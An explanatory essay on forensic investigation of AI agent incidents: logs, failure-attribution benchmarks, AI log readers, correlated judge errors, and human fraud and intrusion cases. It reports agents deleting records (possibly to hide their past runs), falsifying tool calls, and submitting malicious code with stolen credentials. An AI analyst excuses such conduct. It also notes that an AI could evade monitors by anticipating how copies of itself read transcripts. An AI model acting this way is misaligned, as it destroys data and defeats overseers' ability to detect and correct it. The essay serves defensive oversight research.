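An agent's reasons are harder to recover than its actions. The transcript includes only the reasoning that the model's provider chooses to release, which for several leading models is a summary or an encrypted block. OpenClaw also doesn't save the full text the model was given at each step. That text includes memory files, which the agent or its user may have changed since.

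An investigator also can't rely on repeating the act. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file that it checks periodically. They say such variation arises because the model chooses its words partly at random, the text it receives differs slightly between runs, and outside services give different replies. Settings files and folder layouts stayed the same across runs, but the agent's reasoning, choice of tools and notes varied. Someone who searched only for scheduled jobs could miss a reminder, and failure to reproduce a trace is weak evidence that the original act didn't happen.

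The study catalogues what an examiner can find and gives no accuracy score. It used one operating system and did not examine memory, network traffic or how long the traces last. Gruber and Hilgert also knew which actions they had performed, so they did not test whether someone without that knowledge could work out what those actions were.

### An invented log

Suppose an operator asks an agent to install a program, and an investigator later has this log.

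| Time | Recorded event |
|---|---|
| 14:02 | The operator asks for the new version of a sales program |
| 14:05 | The installer stops and reports that it needs 2 GB more disk space |
| 14:06 | The agent lists the folders: photos (9 GB), archive (6 GB), run_records (3 GB) |
| 14:07 | The agent writes that it needs space and that the run records are old |
| 14:07 | The agent deletes run_records, and the system confirms the deletion |
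| 14:09 | The installation succeeds |

The log shows that the agent deleted a 3 GB folder after an error about disk space, and that the installation then worked. It also indicates that the agent wrote that it needed space, but it does not establish that this was why the agent deleted the folder.

The agent may have chosen the smallest folder that would free enough space, or it may have wanted to destroy the records of its own earlier runs and used the error as an excuse. Suppose an agent that only needed space would choose this folder 40% of the time, and one that wanted to destroy the records would choose it 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.4, or about 2.4, well below the threshold of 8 for strong evidence. The agent's remark adds little evidence, because an agent with either motive could have written it.

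The agent never opened the folder during this run, so if it had a motive to hide something, it must have learned or guessed the folder's contents some other way. An investigator could check its memory files for evidence of this. If the same model is still available, the investigator could also restore the machine and rerun the task.

Suppose the agent deletes the folder in 19 of 20 reruns, but in only 8 of 20 when the investigator renames it "holiday_video". The name clearly affects the choice, but even a considerate agent might think old run records more disposable than somebody's holiday video. The reruns show what influences the agent's behaviour, though the investigator still has to infer the motive.

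### Which step caused the failure

A narrower "why" question is which step made a task fail. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the first large test of this, Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. The task is to find the "decisive error", the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned failure into success.

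Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours labelling the failures. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled the difficult cases by discussion. Of the automated methods the researchers tested, the best at identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best at identifying the exact step was right 14.2% of the time.

By October 2026 the scores were much higher. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works backwards from the visible failure, following which steps used information from earlier ones. It also looks for loops in which the agents repeat themselves without progress. It shortlists up to four steps, and a language model judges whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. The method found the exact step in 50.0% of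 the 126 logs from automatically designed systems and 32.8% of the 58 logs from a hand-built system. It outperformed ten other approaches on both sets of logs, but on the hand-built system it beat the next best by only about two logs.

Part of the difficulty is that the Who&When logs contain what the agents produced but not the instructions and messages they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge that this makes at least 21% of the cases impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 new failures with complete records. An AI investigator found the exact step in 30% of them, compared with 17% when it saw only the agents' outputs. Letting it rerun the system from a suspected step raised the score to 33%. The investigator also had the correct answer to each failed task, which someone examining a real incident may lack.

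Even recent models still have difficulty finding mistakes in long runs. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first mistake in runs of up to 200 steps. The best of six leading models found it in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of runs in which an agent operated a computer. A small model the researchers trained on the human labels did better than all six, so the skill seems learnable.

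| Test | Failures | Best score for the exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When in 2025, Zhang and colleagues | 184 short and long logs | 14.2% |
| Who&When in 2026, Liao and colleagues | 126 from automatically designed systems | 50.0% |
| Who&When in 2026, Liao and colleagues | 58 from a hand-built system | 32.8% |
| Complete records with reruns, Chen and colleagues | 220 | 33.3% |
| Long software runs, leading models, Rahman and colleagues | Natural failures marked by people | 26.8% |

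These scores measure how well a reader picks out the step that mattered. The steps are already in the log, so the scores don't mean that investigators fail to find out what the agents did. People also disagree about which step mattered. Two annotators in the study by Rahman and colleagues reached an agreement of 0.73 on the first mistake, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

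The same study contains a real run much like the invented log. An agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The run still passed its test. An investigator would never see this log in a benchmark that starts from failed tasks, or at a company that examined only its failures.

Researchers can avoid arguments about what caused a failure by introducing the cause themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures. Its makers produced each one by inserting a single error into a successful run, and they kept only the cases in which the error made the run fail. The label for each failure's cause therefore doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

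A planted error can leave marks that a natural one would not. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that reads the words of one step at a time and can't compare steps. It found the planted error in all 311 runs of one system and 95% of 3,276 runs of another. In the 311 runs, the agent's recorded reasoning also almost always stopped after the error, so choosing the last step with recorded reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. The language model GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, scored 58.8%.

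Models that Xu and Gao trained on the smaller set scored almost 100%. When the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error, the scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. On another benchmark, a similar word-based classifier found 66% of planted errors but 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of planted errors and 55% of natural ones. A high score on planted errors is therefore poor evidence that a method would work on a real incident.

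### From the transcript to the program

Sometimes the cause is outside the agent, in a document that someone has tampered with. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, tried to find the exact place in an application's code where such material first entered. In one case, a research assistant called GPT-Researcher had produced a false report. Its transcript was detailed enough to rule out manipulated web pages and the model simply making it up, so the remaining explanation was a poisoned document in its knowledge base. But the transcript did not record which function had loaded the document, and 1,518 function calls remained as possible sources.

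The Origin tool traces how data moves through the source code and groups functions by the kind of information they handle, such as web content or stored documents. An analyst can then query only the code that carries stored documents into the model's instructions. The developers first have to label between 2% and 9% of the functions by hand.

The researchers tested Origin on eight attacks against five applications. An analyst identified the correct entry point every time, using two to four queries per attack. Three existing code-analysis tools succeeded in only one of 24 attempts, although the researchers had told them the entry point and asked them only to confirm the path from it.

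Eight out of eight is encouraging, but a method that fails a quarter of the time would still succeed in all eight about 10% of the time (0.75⁸). The tests covered only two kinds of attack, and the only user trial, with four people, was about labelling functions. Origin is designed for applications whose code fixes the order of the steps, so it doesn't cover agents like OpenClaw, where the model decides what to do next. If an agent acted on a preference it had acquired in training, there would be no malicious document and therefore no entry point to find.

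### Rebuilding an attack from damaged logs

All these experiments leave the records intact or remove fields in a controlled way. *HunterAgent* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker destroys or falsifies some of the records. Its records come from attacks on ordinary computers and show events such as one program starting another or opening a network connection, not the actions of AI agents. It used 75 attack scenarios, 35 from three public collections and 40 that the researchers' own teams carried out. A program removed or altered records in the public collections after the attacks, while the teams did so during theirs.

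HunterAgent tries to reconstruct the chain of events between a confirmed alert and a later event. A language model proposes a missing link, and a separate program with fixed rules looks for an independent surviving record that matches it, such as a network log with the same addresses and ports. If the program finds one, the link counts as verified. Otherwise, the link remains a guess and receives a penalty, which is higher if the link is unlike known attacks or its timing is unusual. The system abandons any chain whose total penalty exceeds a limit, and it reports "insufficient evidence" if no chain is left. The final report keeps verified links separate from guesses.

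With 30% of the records suppressed, HunterAgent had an average F1 score of 86.1%. This score combines precision, the share of reported links that are real, with recall, the share of real links that the system reports. In the researchers' own 40 attacks, precision was 91.3% and recall was 82.7%. An ordinary AI agent with equivalent search tools had similar recall (78.4%) but much lower precision (46.2%).

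The safeguards therefore helped mainly by preventing false links. HunterAgent included at least one impossible link, such as a program acting before it had started, in 6.4% of the chains it reconstructed, compared with 61.5% for the ordinary agent. These figures exclude links that are false but possible, which still lower precision.

The next table shows how HunterAgent's results on one public collection changed as more records disappeared.

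| Records missing | Precision | Recall | Investigations that reached the cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.1% | 88.4% | 2.9% |
| 30% | 90.4% | 81.5% | 15.3% |
| 50% | 87.2% | 59.8% | 70.1% |
| 70% | 84.0% | 27.3% | 95.7% |

Destroying records made HunterAgent miss real links much more than it made the system report false ones. With 70% of the records lost, it missed nearly three-quarters of the links, but most of those it reported were real. This depends on at least one independent source surviving outside the attacker's control. If an attacker erased every source, the system would stop without an answer.

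Forged records reduced precision more. When the attacker added false network records designed to match false links, precision fell from 90.4% to 81.7%. When the attacker also suppressed 30% of program-start records, precision fell to 76.1% and recall to 60.4%. These attackers knew how HunterAgent worked, so the experiments are a fairly demanding test of this one method. They don't show how an attacker would fare against an investigator whose methods it didn't know.

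There is no comparable test here of an AI agent that shapes its own transcript to mislead later readers. Yun and colleagues tried to prepare one, in which text planted in a document would lead the agent to blame an innocent source. The planted text did not reach the agent in any of the 214 runs they completed. In another 189 runs, they delivered an instruction to conceal the attack. But they drew the 64 cases for the AI readers only from runs with no attack or the plainest kind, so neither reader examined an agent that had been told to hide something.

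## AI systems as readers of the logs

Most of the readers in those experiments were AI models. Real investigations now rely on them too, because the records are too long for people to read. The transcripts that OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues often ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A three-million-token transcript is roughly 2.25 million words, which would take about 150 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If all 1,300 transcripts were that long, reading them would take one person about a hundred years of full-time work.

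On their last visit, the investigators could send GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, one pass through the same amount of text takes about ten minutes. They made twelve passes, each to look for a different kind of behaviour.

Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts was larger still. The first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and a person who spent one minute on each would have needed about 80 years of full-time work.

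Reading only a sample of the logs is cheaper. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) point out in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that network engineers sometimes log only one packet of data in 1,000. A sample that small can show general traffic patterns, but it would almost certainly have missed all of Anthropic's break-ins.

Srikumar and Nguyen also describe reading in stages, with a light check on everything and more compute-intensive analysis only for what the check flags. This cut the extra computation for one of Anthropic's live safeguards from 23% to about 1%. The risk is that nobody looks again at anything the first check doesn't flag.

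### A reader that had taken part in the incident

About 5% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues spent their $400,000 of free computing on the same model, which did most of their analysis.

In each pass, Sol read the transcripts one section at a time, listed the entries that best matched the behaviour in question, and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another Sol agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote a report. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read many messages and parts of many transcripts themselves, but an analysis agent had usually chosen those parts.

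The investigators caught several errors, some of them late. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators asked an agent to look for anything interesting, many of its claims did not hold up when checked. Sol also had trouble following the falsified tool calls, which often involved complicated background processes. The investigators expect other errors remain. They believe a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

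Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another Sol agent to review the behaviour, it replied that the first agent might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. An agent's stated reasoning had similarly persuaded some of Anthropic's new monitors.

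The investigators had no protection against an analyst that lied. Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and the investigators worried that reading about this cooperation might encourage more of it. They noticed no lies, but were not confident that they would have noticed any.

These problems weaken a finding less when a person can check it. If Sol reports that a certain tool call posted a certain message, a person can open the transcript and compare the two. A summary of why hundreds of agents joined an attack is much harder to check because it rests on many small judgements. A missed event is even harder to catch because the AI reports nothing to check. Even so, Wijk and colleagues think a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had.

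### Safeguards that block an investigation

Hugging Face first sent the attack logs to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. The safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and ran the analysis on its own machines. This also kept the passwords and keys in the logs inside the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but it does not argue against safeguards on commercial models.

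Wijk and colleagues also had trouble with cybersecurity filters at first. OpenAI then gave them access to Sol without the filters, which they describe as crucial. The company under investigation therefore supplied both the records and the model used to read them, and outsiders in that position have to trust the company on both.

### When two readers miss the same things

A second reader is a useful safeguard only if it catches incidents that the first one missed. Suppose the logs contain 1,000 incidents and each of two readers misses 20% of them. If their misses are independent, both miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2), or 40 incidents. If they miss the same incidents, 200 remain undetected, as many as with one reader.

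Most real pairs are somewhere in between. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Then:

share that both miss = 0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.16ρ

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this correlation for AI models that chose the better of two answers. The next table applies the paper's figures to the example. This assumes that misses in logs would be as strongly correlated as errors on that task, which nobody has tested.

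| Pair of reviewers | Error correlation | Incidents both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers | 0 | 40 |
| A leading model and a small open-weight model | 0.07 | 51 |
| Two leading models from different developers | 0.42 | 107 |
| Average pair among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 130 |
| Reviewers that always make the same errors | 1 | 200 |

If two leading models from different developers read the same logs, the second would therefore catch fewer than half of the incidents the first missed, compared with 80% if their errors were independent.

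Other studies have found similar overlaps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Wrong answers picked at random would have matched about 13% and 33% of the time. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers and similar designs.

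Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

Adding more readers helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent voters that would provide as much information:

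effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more similar models can't raise the number of effective votes above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent voters would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models provided only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes on similar questions.

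Both studies treated the most common answer among human annotators as correct, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. None of these studies used logs of agents' actions, so they are better evidence that the overlap exists than of how large it would be in an investigation.

AI judges also seem to be lenient towards models like themselves. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. The link weakened but remained after the researchers allowed for the accuracy of the models being marked. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored ten percentage points higher on a multiple-choice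 version of the test.

A judge can favour a related model without intending to, because it can't recognise a mistake it would make itself. In a log search, the reader might accept an action for the same reason the agent chose it. An AI trying to hide something could exploit this by considering how a copy of itself would read the transcript.

### Choosing readers that differ

Using models from different developers is an easy first step, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but only by about seven percentage points on one set of questions and two on the other. They also found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which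 have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

Measuring the overlap and choosing models accordingly works better. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members of each. The replacements were less accurate individually, but replacing strong models that duplicated each other made the panels' errors 25% to 56% more diverse by the researchers' measure and slightly raised the panels' accuracy.

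A weaker reader can therefore be worth adding. If a strong model misses 10% of incidents and a weak one misses 35%, with an error correlation of 0.07, together they miss about 4.5%. Two strong models that each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.42, together miss about 4.8%. But the weak model will probably also raise more false alarms, which somebody has to check. More independent errors also don't guarantee a better majority vote. In one of the tests by Hossain and colleagues, a mixed panel of eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone were right 93.3% of the time.

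In Kohli's study, established methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters, even when the methods could use the correct answers.

An investigator could also give the readers different evidence. Copies of Mythos 5 judged its tool results better when they saw them without the rest of the run. The investigator could similarly show the agent's reasoning to one reader and hide it from another. This might keep persuasive reasoning from swaying both readers, but it would not help with an action that looks normal on its own.

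### Planting known events

An auditor can estimate how much a reader misses by planting known events in the logs and counting how many the reader reports. If the reader finds 80 of 100, the estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 28%. If the reader finds all 100, it could still be missing up to about 3% of such events. Giving the same logs to two readers also shows how often both miss the same event. If each misses 20%, both would miss about four of the 100 events if their errors were independent, and about 11 if the correlation were 0.42.

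Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a comparable test on source code. Anthropic gave models old versions of four programs that contained 21 known bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

Part of the improvement may have come from memory. When Anthropic asked about the bugs without showing the code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten disclosed by the end of 2024. On nine bugs that no model recalled, the three models scored zero, one and five. Planted events should therefore be new to the model reading the logs. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 break-in, which lets others check its analysis but makes the transcript a poor test for any model trained on it.

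Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs by reviewing the code, but 20 when the researchers also told it which rule the program was supposed to follow. An AI reading logs may likewise score much better when it knows what kind of event to look for than in an open search, so the auditor should give it no more guidance in the test than in the real investigation.

Planted events can also be easier to spot than natural ones, as Xu and Gao found with failures in agents' logs, and they represent only the kinds of misconduct the auditor has thought of. A score on known items does not measure how many unknown ones remain. In the bug test, the models found 316 further bugs that were not on the list, 127 of them new to the programs' maintainers.

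### Random reading by people

People can read a random sample of the transcripts that AI readers have cleared. People's errors may overlap less than the AI readers' errors do. By Kohli's measure, human annotators provided between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three sets of questions, while the nine models provided between 2.2 and 2.5.

Random reading is still a poor way to find rare incidents. If incidents were as common as in Anthropic's July search, people would have to read about 70,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one incident. That would be impossible at 150 hours per transcript, and even short transcripts would take a large staff. Such work is also hard to do well for long. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a burnout rate of 71% among staff in security monitoring centres, who face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss important ones.

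People can use their time better by checking the AI's reports against the transcripts. If one report in ten is misleading, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one, though the checker would still have to read enough of the transcript to recognise the problem. The sample has to be random rather than drawn from the AI's highlights, because an AI reader that misjudges what is important will leave the same things out of them.

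### Keeping the records for better readers

If the original records survive, someone can repeat a search that failed. Within weeks, Wijk and colleagues searched again, this time specifically for tampering, and found the falsified tool calls that their search for deception had missed. They used the same model both times, so the improvement came from a better question and more complete data.

A better model may add more, since the rise from one to 15 bugs suggests that AI readers are improving quickly, even if memory explains part of it. But given the trend that Goel and colleagues found, newer models may also share more of their remaining mistakes, so several of them could miss the same incident. Events planted earlier can help check for this, provided nobody has published them.

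Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank would find it impractical to store and process every reasoning step and tool call of its agents, and they recommend keeping more detail for riskier work. Organisations might therefore keep an AI's summary and delete the transcript. In the case of the malicious code submission, that would have left Sol's misleading account without the evidence that contradicted it.

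## Human cases: how separate records exposed hidden acts, or failed to

A second record, kept by someone the actor doesn't control, often adds more than a second reader of the same transcript, who may miss what the first reader missed. Someone who disguises an unauthorised payment in the company's ledger, for example, still has to make the ledger agree with the bank's records. Official reports on human cases show how much comparing such records (cross-source correlation) can uncover, and how easily people neglect to do it.

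### The arithmetic of several records

Suppose five organisations each hold a record of an act, and each record has a 30% chance of giving the act away to someone who checks it. If these chances are independent, the act survives all five checks with probability 0.7⁵, so:

chance that at least one record gives the act away = 1 − 0.7⁵ = 1 − 0.168 ≈ 83%

Five weak checks therefore add up to a fairly strong one. But records that look separate often have a common source. If an accountant copies figures from the ledger into the tax return, comparing the two will reveal only copying errors.

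| Where the five records come from | Chance that at least one gives the act away |
|---|---|
| Five independent sources | 83% |
| Three independent sources | 66% |
| Two independent sources | 51% |
| One source, which the others copy | 30% |

The actor's skill can also make the records dependent, even if different organisations keep them. Suppose half of all actors are careful, so that each record has a 10% chance of exposing them, and half are careless, so that each has a 50% chance. The average for each record is still 30%, but the chance that at least one of the five exposes the actor falls from 83% to 69%. For a careful actor it is only 41%. Dependence can also raise the chance above 83%, if each record tends to work where the others fail.

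These figures hold only if somebody checks every record and takes a mismatch seriously. Records of honest acts sometimes disagree too, for example because one side books a payment a day late. If each of the five records has a 5% chance of an innocent mismatch, about 23% of honest acts will produce at least one. An investigator who has seen many harmless mismatches may dismiss a real one.

### Madoff and the securities depository

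Bernard Madoff ran a long-established New York brokerage. He also ran an investment business that sent customers statements of share and option trades that never took place. The investment business was a Ponzi scheme, in which he paid customers' withdrawals from other customers' deposits.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received six substantive complaints about Madoff between June 1992 and December 2008. It carried out three examinations and two investigations without discovering the fraud, which came to light when Madoff confessed. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff’s Ponzi Scheme* (2009) describes these failures. Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC’s Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure* includes long extracts from the report's summary.

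One obvious test was to ask the Depository Trust Company, which records the shares that each US brokerage holds. If Madoff's customers owned the shares on their statements, the depository should have listed them in his firm's account.

Examiners appeared to make this comparison in November 1992. The SEC's *NASD Cause Examination* (1992) describes how they traced one group of customers' holdings to Madoff's own stock list, and then to a depository statement, which the list "exactly matched". But Madoff had given them both documents and could have forged one to agree with the other, so the match was almost no evidence that he was honest. The SEC later alleged that Madoff's employee Frank DiPascali had made fake depository reports to help the fraud survive audits and examinations, according to Quimbee's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Frank DiPascali, Jr.*

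The customers had invested through two accountants, Avellino and Bienes, who owed them about $30 million more than the pair's accounts with Madoff could cover. *Expert Report of Bruce G. Dubinsky* (Dubinsky, 2024) explains that Madoff's business filled the gap with a new account full of invented trades. The forgery satisfied the examiners but created a new discrepancy in the firm's own files. The trades went back to November 1989, but the firm numbered its accounts in order, and the new account's number fell between those of accounts opened in May and September 1992.

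The SEC had several later chances to consult someone other than Madoff. In December 2003, its staff drafted a letter asking the brokers' regulator for Madoff's trading data, but never sent it. In 2005, they asked Barclays, a bank that Madoff said he used, for records of his trades. Barclays replied that his account had shown no recent activity, but mentioned that he had a relationship with its British affiliate. An SEC official assumed that Madoff had traded through a foreign firm, and nobody asked the affiliate.

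In 2006, Madoff gave investigators his account number at the depository and assumed they would call the depository on Monday and expose him. They never called, and he later told the inspector general that he was astonished.

After the collapse, consultants working for the inspector general made the missing comparison between Madoff's records and the depository's. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) gives the result for shares of 14 large companies on 26 January 2005. Madoff's records for a single client fund showed 35,682,300 shares. The depository had 90,200 in his firm's account, most of which probably belonged to the brokerage's ordinary business.

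The consultants also compared another client's statements with the trades that Madoff's firm had reported to the market. The statements showed two to 12 times as many shares traded as the firm had reported, for every stock and every day the consultants checked. The firm's reported total should have been larger, because it also included the brokerage's other trades.

The consultants knew about the fraud before they started, but concluded only that the comparison would probably have led to its discovery. The American records left out European trading, which Madoff had offered as an explanation. But few of these shares changed hands in Europe before the American markets opened, so his explanation would have been hard to sustain. Madoff himself expected that one call would expose him, which also supports the consultants' view.

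Madoff's customers could not have made the same comparison, because only regulators and the market's own institutions had access to the data. But some mistakes were visible on the customers' statements. Dubinsky found 7,464 trades that had supposedly settled on Saturday 8 January 2000, when the markets were closed. These trades appeared in 3,732 of about 4,215 accounts, so most customers could have found an impossible trade by checking the date on a calendar. Other mistakes were visible only to someone who added the accounts together. On 105 days between 2000 and 2008, the business claimed to have traded more of at least one stock than the whole market had.

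### Rebuilding Madoff's accounts

A court-appointed trustee then had to work out what each customer had really paid in and taken out. *Expert Report of Lisa M. Collura* (2019) describes how her team compared the customers' statements with bank records from December 1998 to December 2008. They matched 99% of about 225,000 deposits and withdrawals. Most of the rest were withdrawals whose cancelled cheques were missing.

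The statements were therefore accurate about cash and false about investments. Customers knew how much they had paid in and received, so they could have noticed a false entry for either, but they had no independent record of the trades.

The team lacked bank records from before December 1998, but Madoff's employees had kept handwritten ledgers. The team first tested the ledgers' reliability on the later decade, for which it had bank records. Over 99% of about 4,700 month-end transactions on the statements matched both the ledgers and the bank records. For December 1990 to November 1998, about 94% of roughly 5,000 such transactions matched the ledgers.

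This is a useful way to replace a lost record, although the evidence for the earlier period is weaker. The same firm produced the statements and the ledgers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with a bank's records would be. The inference also depends on the employees having kept the ledgers as honestly before 1998 as afterwards.

The bank records also contradicted the idea that investments had paid for the withdrawals. The customers' main account earned interest on government debt, but never more than 1% of a year's withdrawals. Collura and Dubinsky worked for the trustee, who had a stake in the outcome of the court cases, but some of the bank records came directly from JPMorgan Chase.

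### The slow logins that exposed the xz backdoor

Somebody investigating an unrelated problem discovered the xz Utils backdoor. xz is free software for compressing files, and many Linux systems include it. According to programmer Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (research!rsc, 2024), an attacker using the name Jia Tan contributed to it diligently for over two years and became a maintainer. The attacker then added hidden code that would have let them run commands on other people's computers without logging in.

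According to defected's *The XZ Utils backdoor*, Jia Tan's name is on 449 of the project's 2,676 recorded changes. Reviewers saw mostly ordinary maintenance, much like the supplier orders that each looked legitimate. The defected program looks for suspicious contributors by counting how often their time zone changes. It flags Jia Tan, with 14 time zone changes, but it also flags the project's honest original maintainer, Lasse Collin, with 36, so an auditor who relied on this test would have had more reason to suspect Collin.

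The engineer Andres Freund found a backdoor in xz without looking for an intruder. Over several weeks, he had noticed that logins on a development version of Debian Linux used too much processing power, and that a tool for finding memory errors gave warnings. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. He traced the delay to xz and at first suspected that somebody had tampered with Debian's copy.

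Freund then found a mismatch between two versions of the software that should have agreed. The project published its source code with a history of every change, and separately published a package for each release. A line needed to activate the hidden code was in the packages but not in the public source. Freund had a reason to compare the two, though anyone could have done so.

The attacker had taken precautions against investigators. Freund found that the hidden code stayed inactive in some environments used to analyse programs, which made it harder to study, but the half-second delay remained. The case is good evidence that an actor can prepare for some forms of investigation and still leave an unexpected side effect. We can't infer much from it about how often such effects are noticed, since a faster version of the same code might not have attracted Freund's attention.

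After Freund published his findings on 29 March 2024, others quickly reconstructed what had happened. His message linked to the changes that had introduced the hidden files, and to later changes that tried to fix the errors they caused. GitHub, which hosted the project, then disabled it, so the links stopped working. The next day, Patrakov (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reposted them with addresses from a surviving copy. *xz backdoor github* describes how another researcher recovered the account's activity from a separate company's database of GitHub events. Cox published his timeline on 1 April.

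The history showed what the account had done but not who controlled it. Freund thought it less likely that the account had been hijacked, because its owner had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. Others tried to infer a location from the times attached to the changes. Those times come from the contributor's own computer, so the contributor could have altered them, just as Madoff could alter his depository statement.

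In the discussion *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, Bachmeyer (2024) found that Jia Tan's busiest period began at 9 a.m. in a time zone three hours behind UTC. That pointed to eastern South America or islands in the Atlantic, which Bachmeyer thought were unlikely bases for the operation. In the same discussion, Alejandro Colomar found a mistake in his own analysis, where some recent time stamps that seemed to place Jia Tan two hours ahead of UTC had probably been copied from Collin's work. The discussion, in April 2024, did not identify anyone.

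### Stolen email and missing logs at Microsoft

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read email belonging to 22 organisations and over 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains that the hackers had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, which mark digital passes as genuine. With it, they could make passes that Microsoft's email service accepted.

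The State Department was the first victim to notice the intrusion. It had paid for a premium service that logged access to individual emails, and its security staff had written an alert for unusual access, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". On 16 June 2023, an analyst saw several of these alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the alert had been wrong before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. By then the hackers had been reading some victims' email for about a month. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

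The log was useful because the staff had listed the programs that normally opened the department's mailboxes and compared new activity with that list. The Board heard that few organisations examined this log in detail, and that smaller ones would struggle to do so.

Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices. On 26 June, it discovered that the hackers were using passes that its own identity system had not issued. After Microsoft cancelled the key, any further use of it had to be hostile, which helped the company distinguish the hackers' activity from everyone else's. The US government also obtained a copy of a server the hackers had rented, and the State Department examined it and found another compromised account.

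CISA imitated the theft and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided creating entries in the premium log. But few if any of the other victims had bought that service. Microsoft could turn on the log for them but could not supply entries it had never collected.

Even the dates of the intrusion were uncertain. Microsoft first reported that the hackers had entered the Commerce Department on 21 June, but audit records it supplied later showed access on 6 June. British investigators could not check what Microsoft told them about earlier activity, because the British victims lacked the detailed logs. The operation may also have begun before the published date of 15 May, since logs were normally kept for only 30 days.

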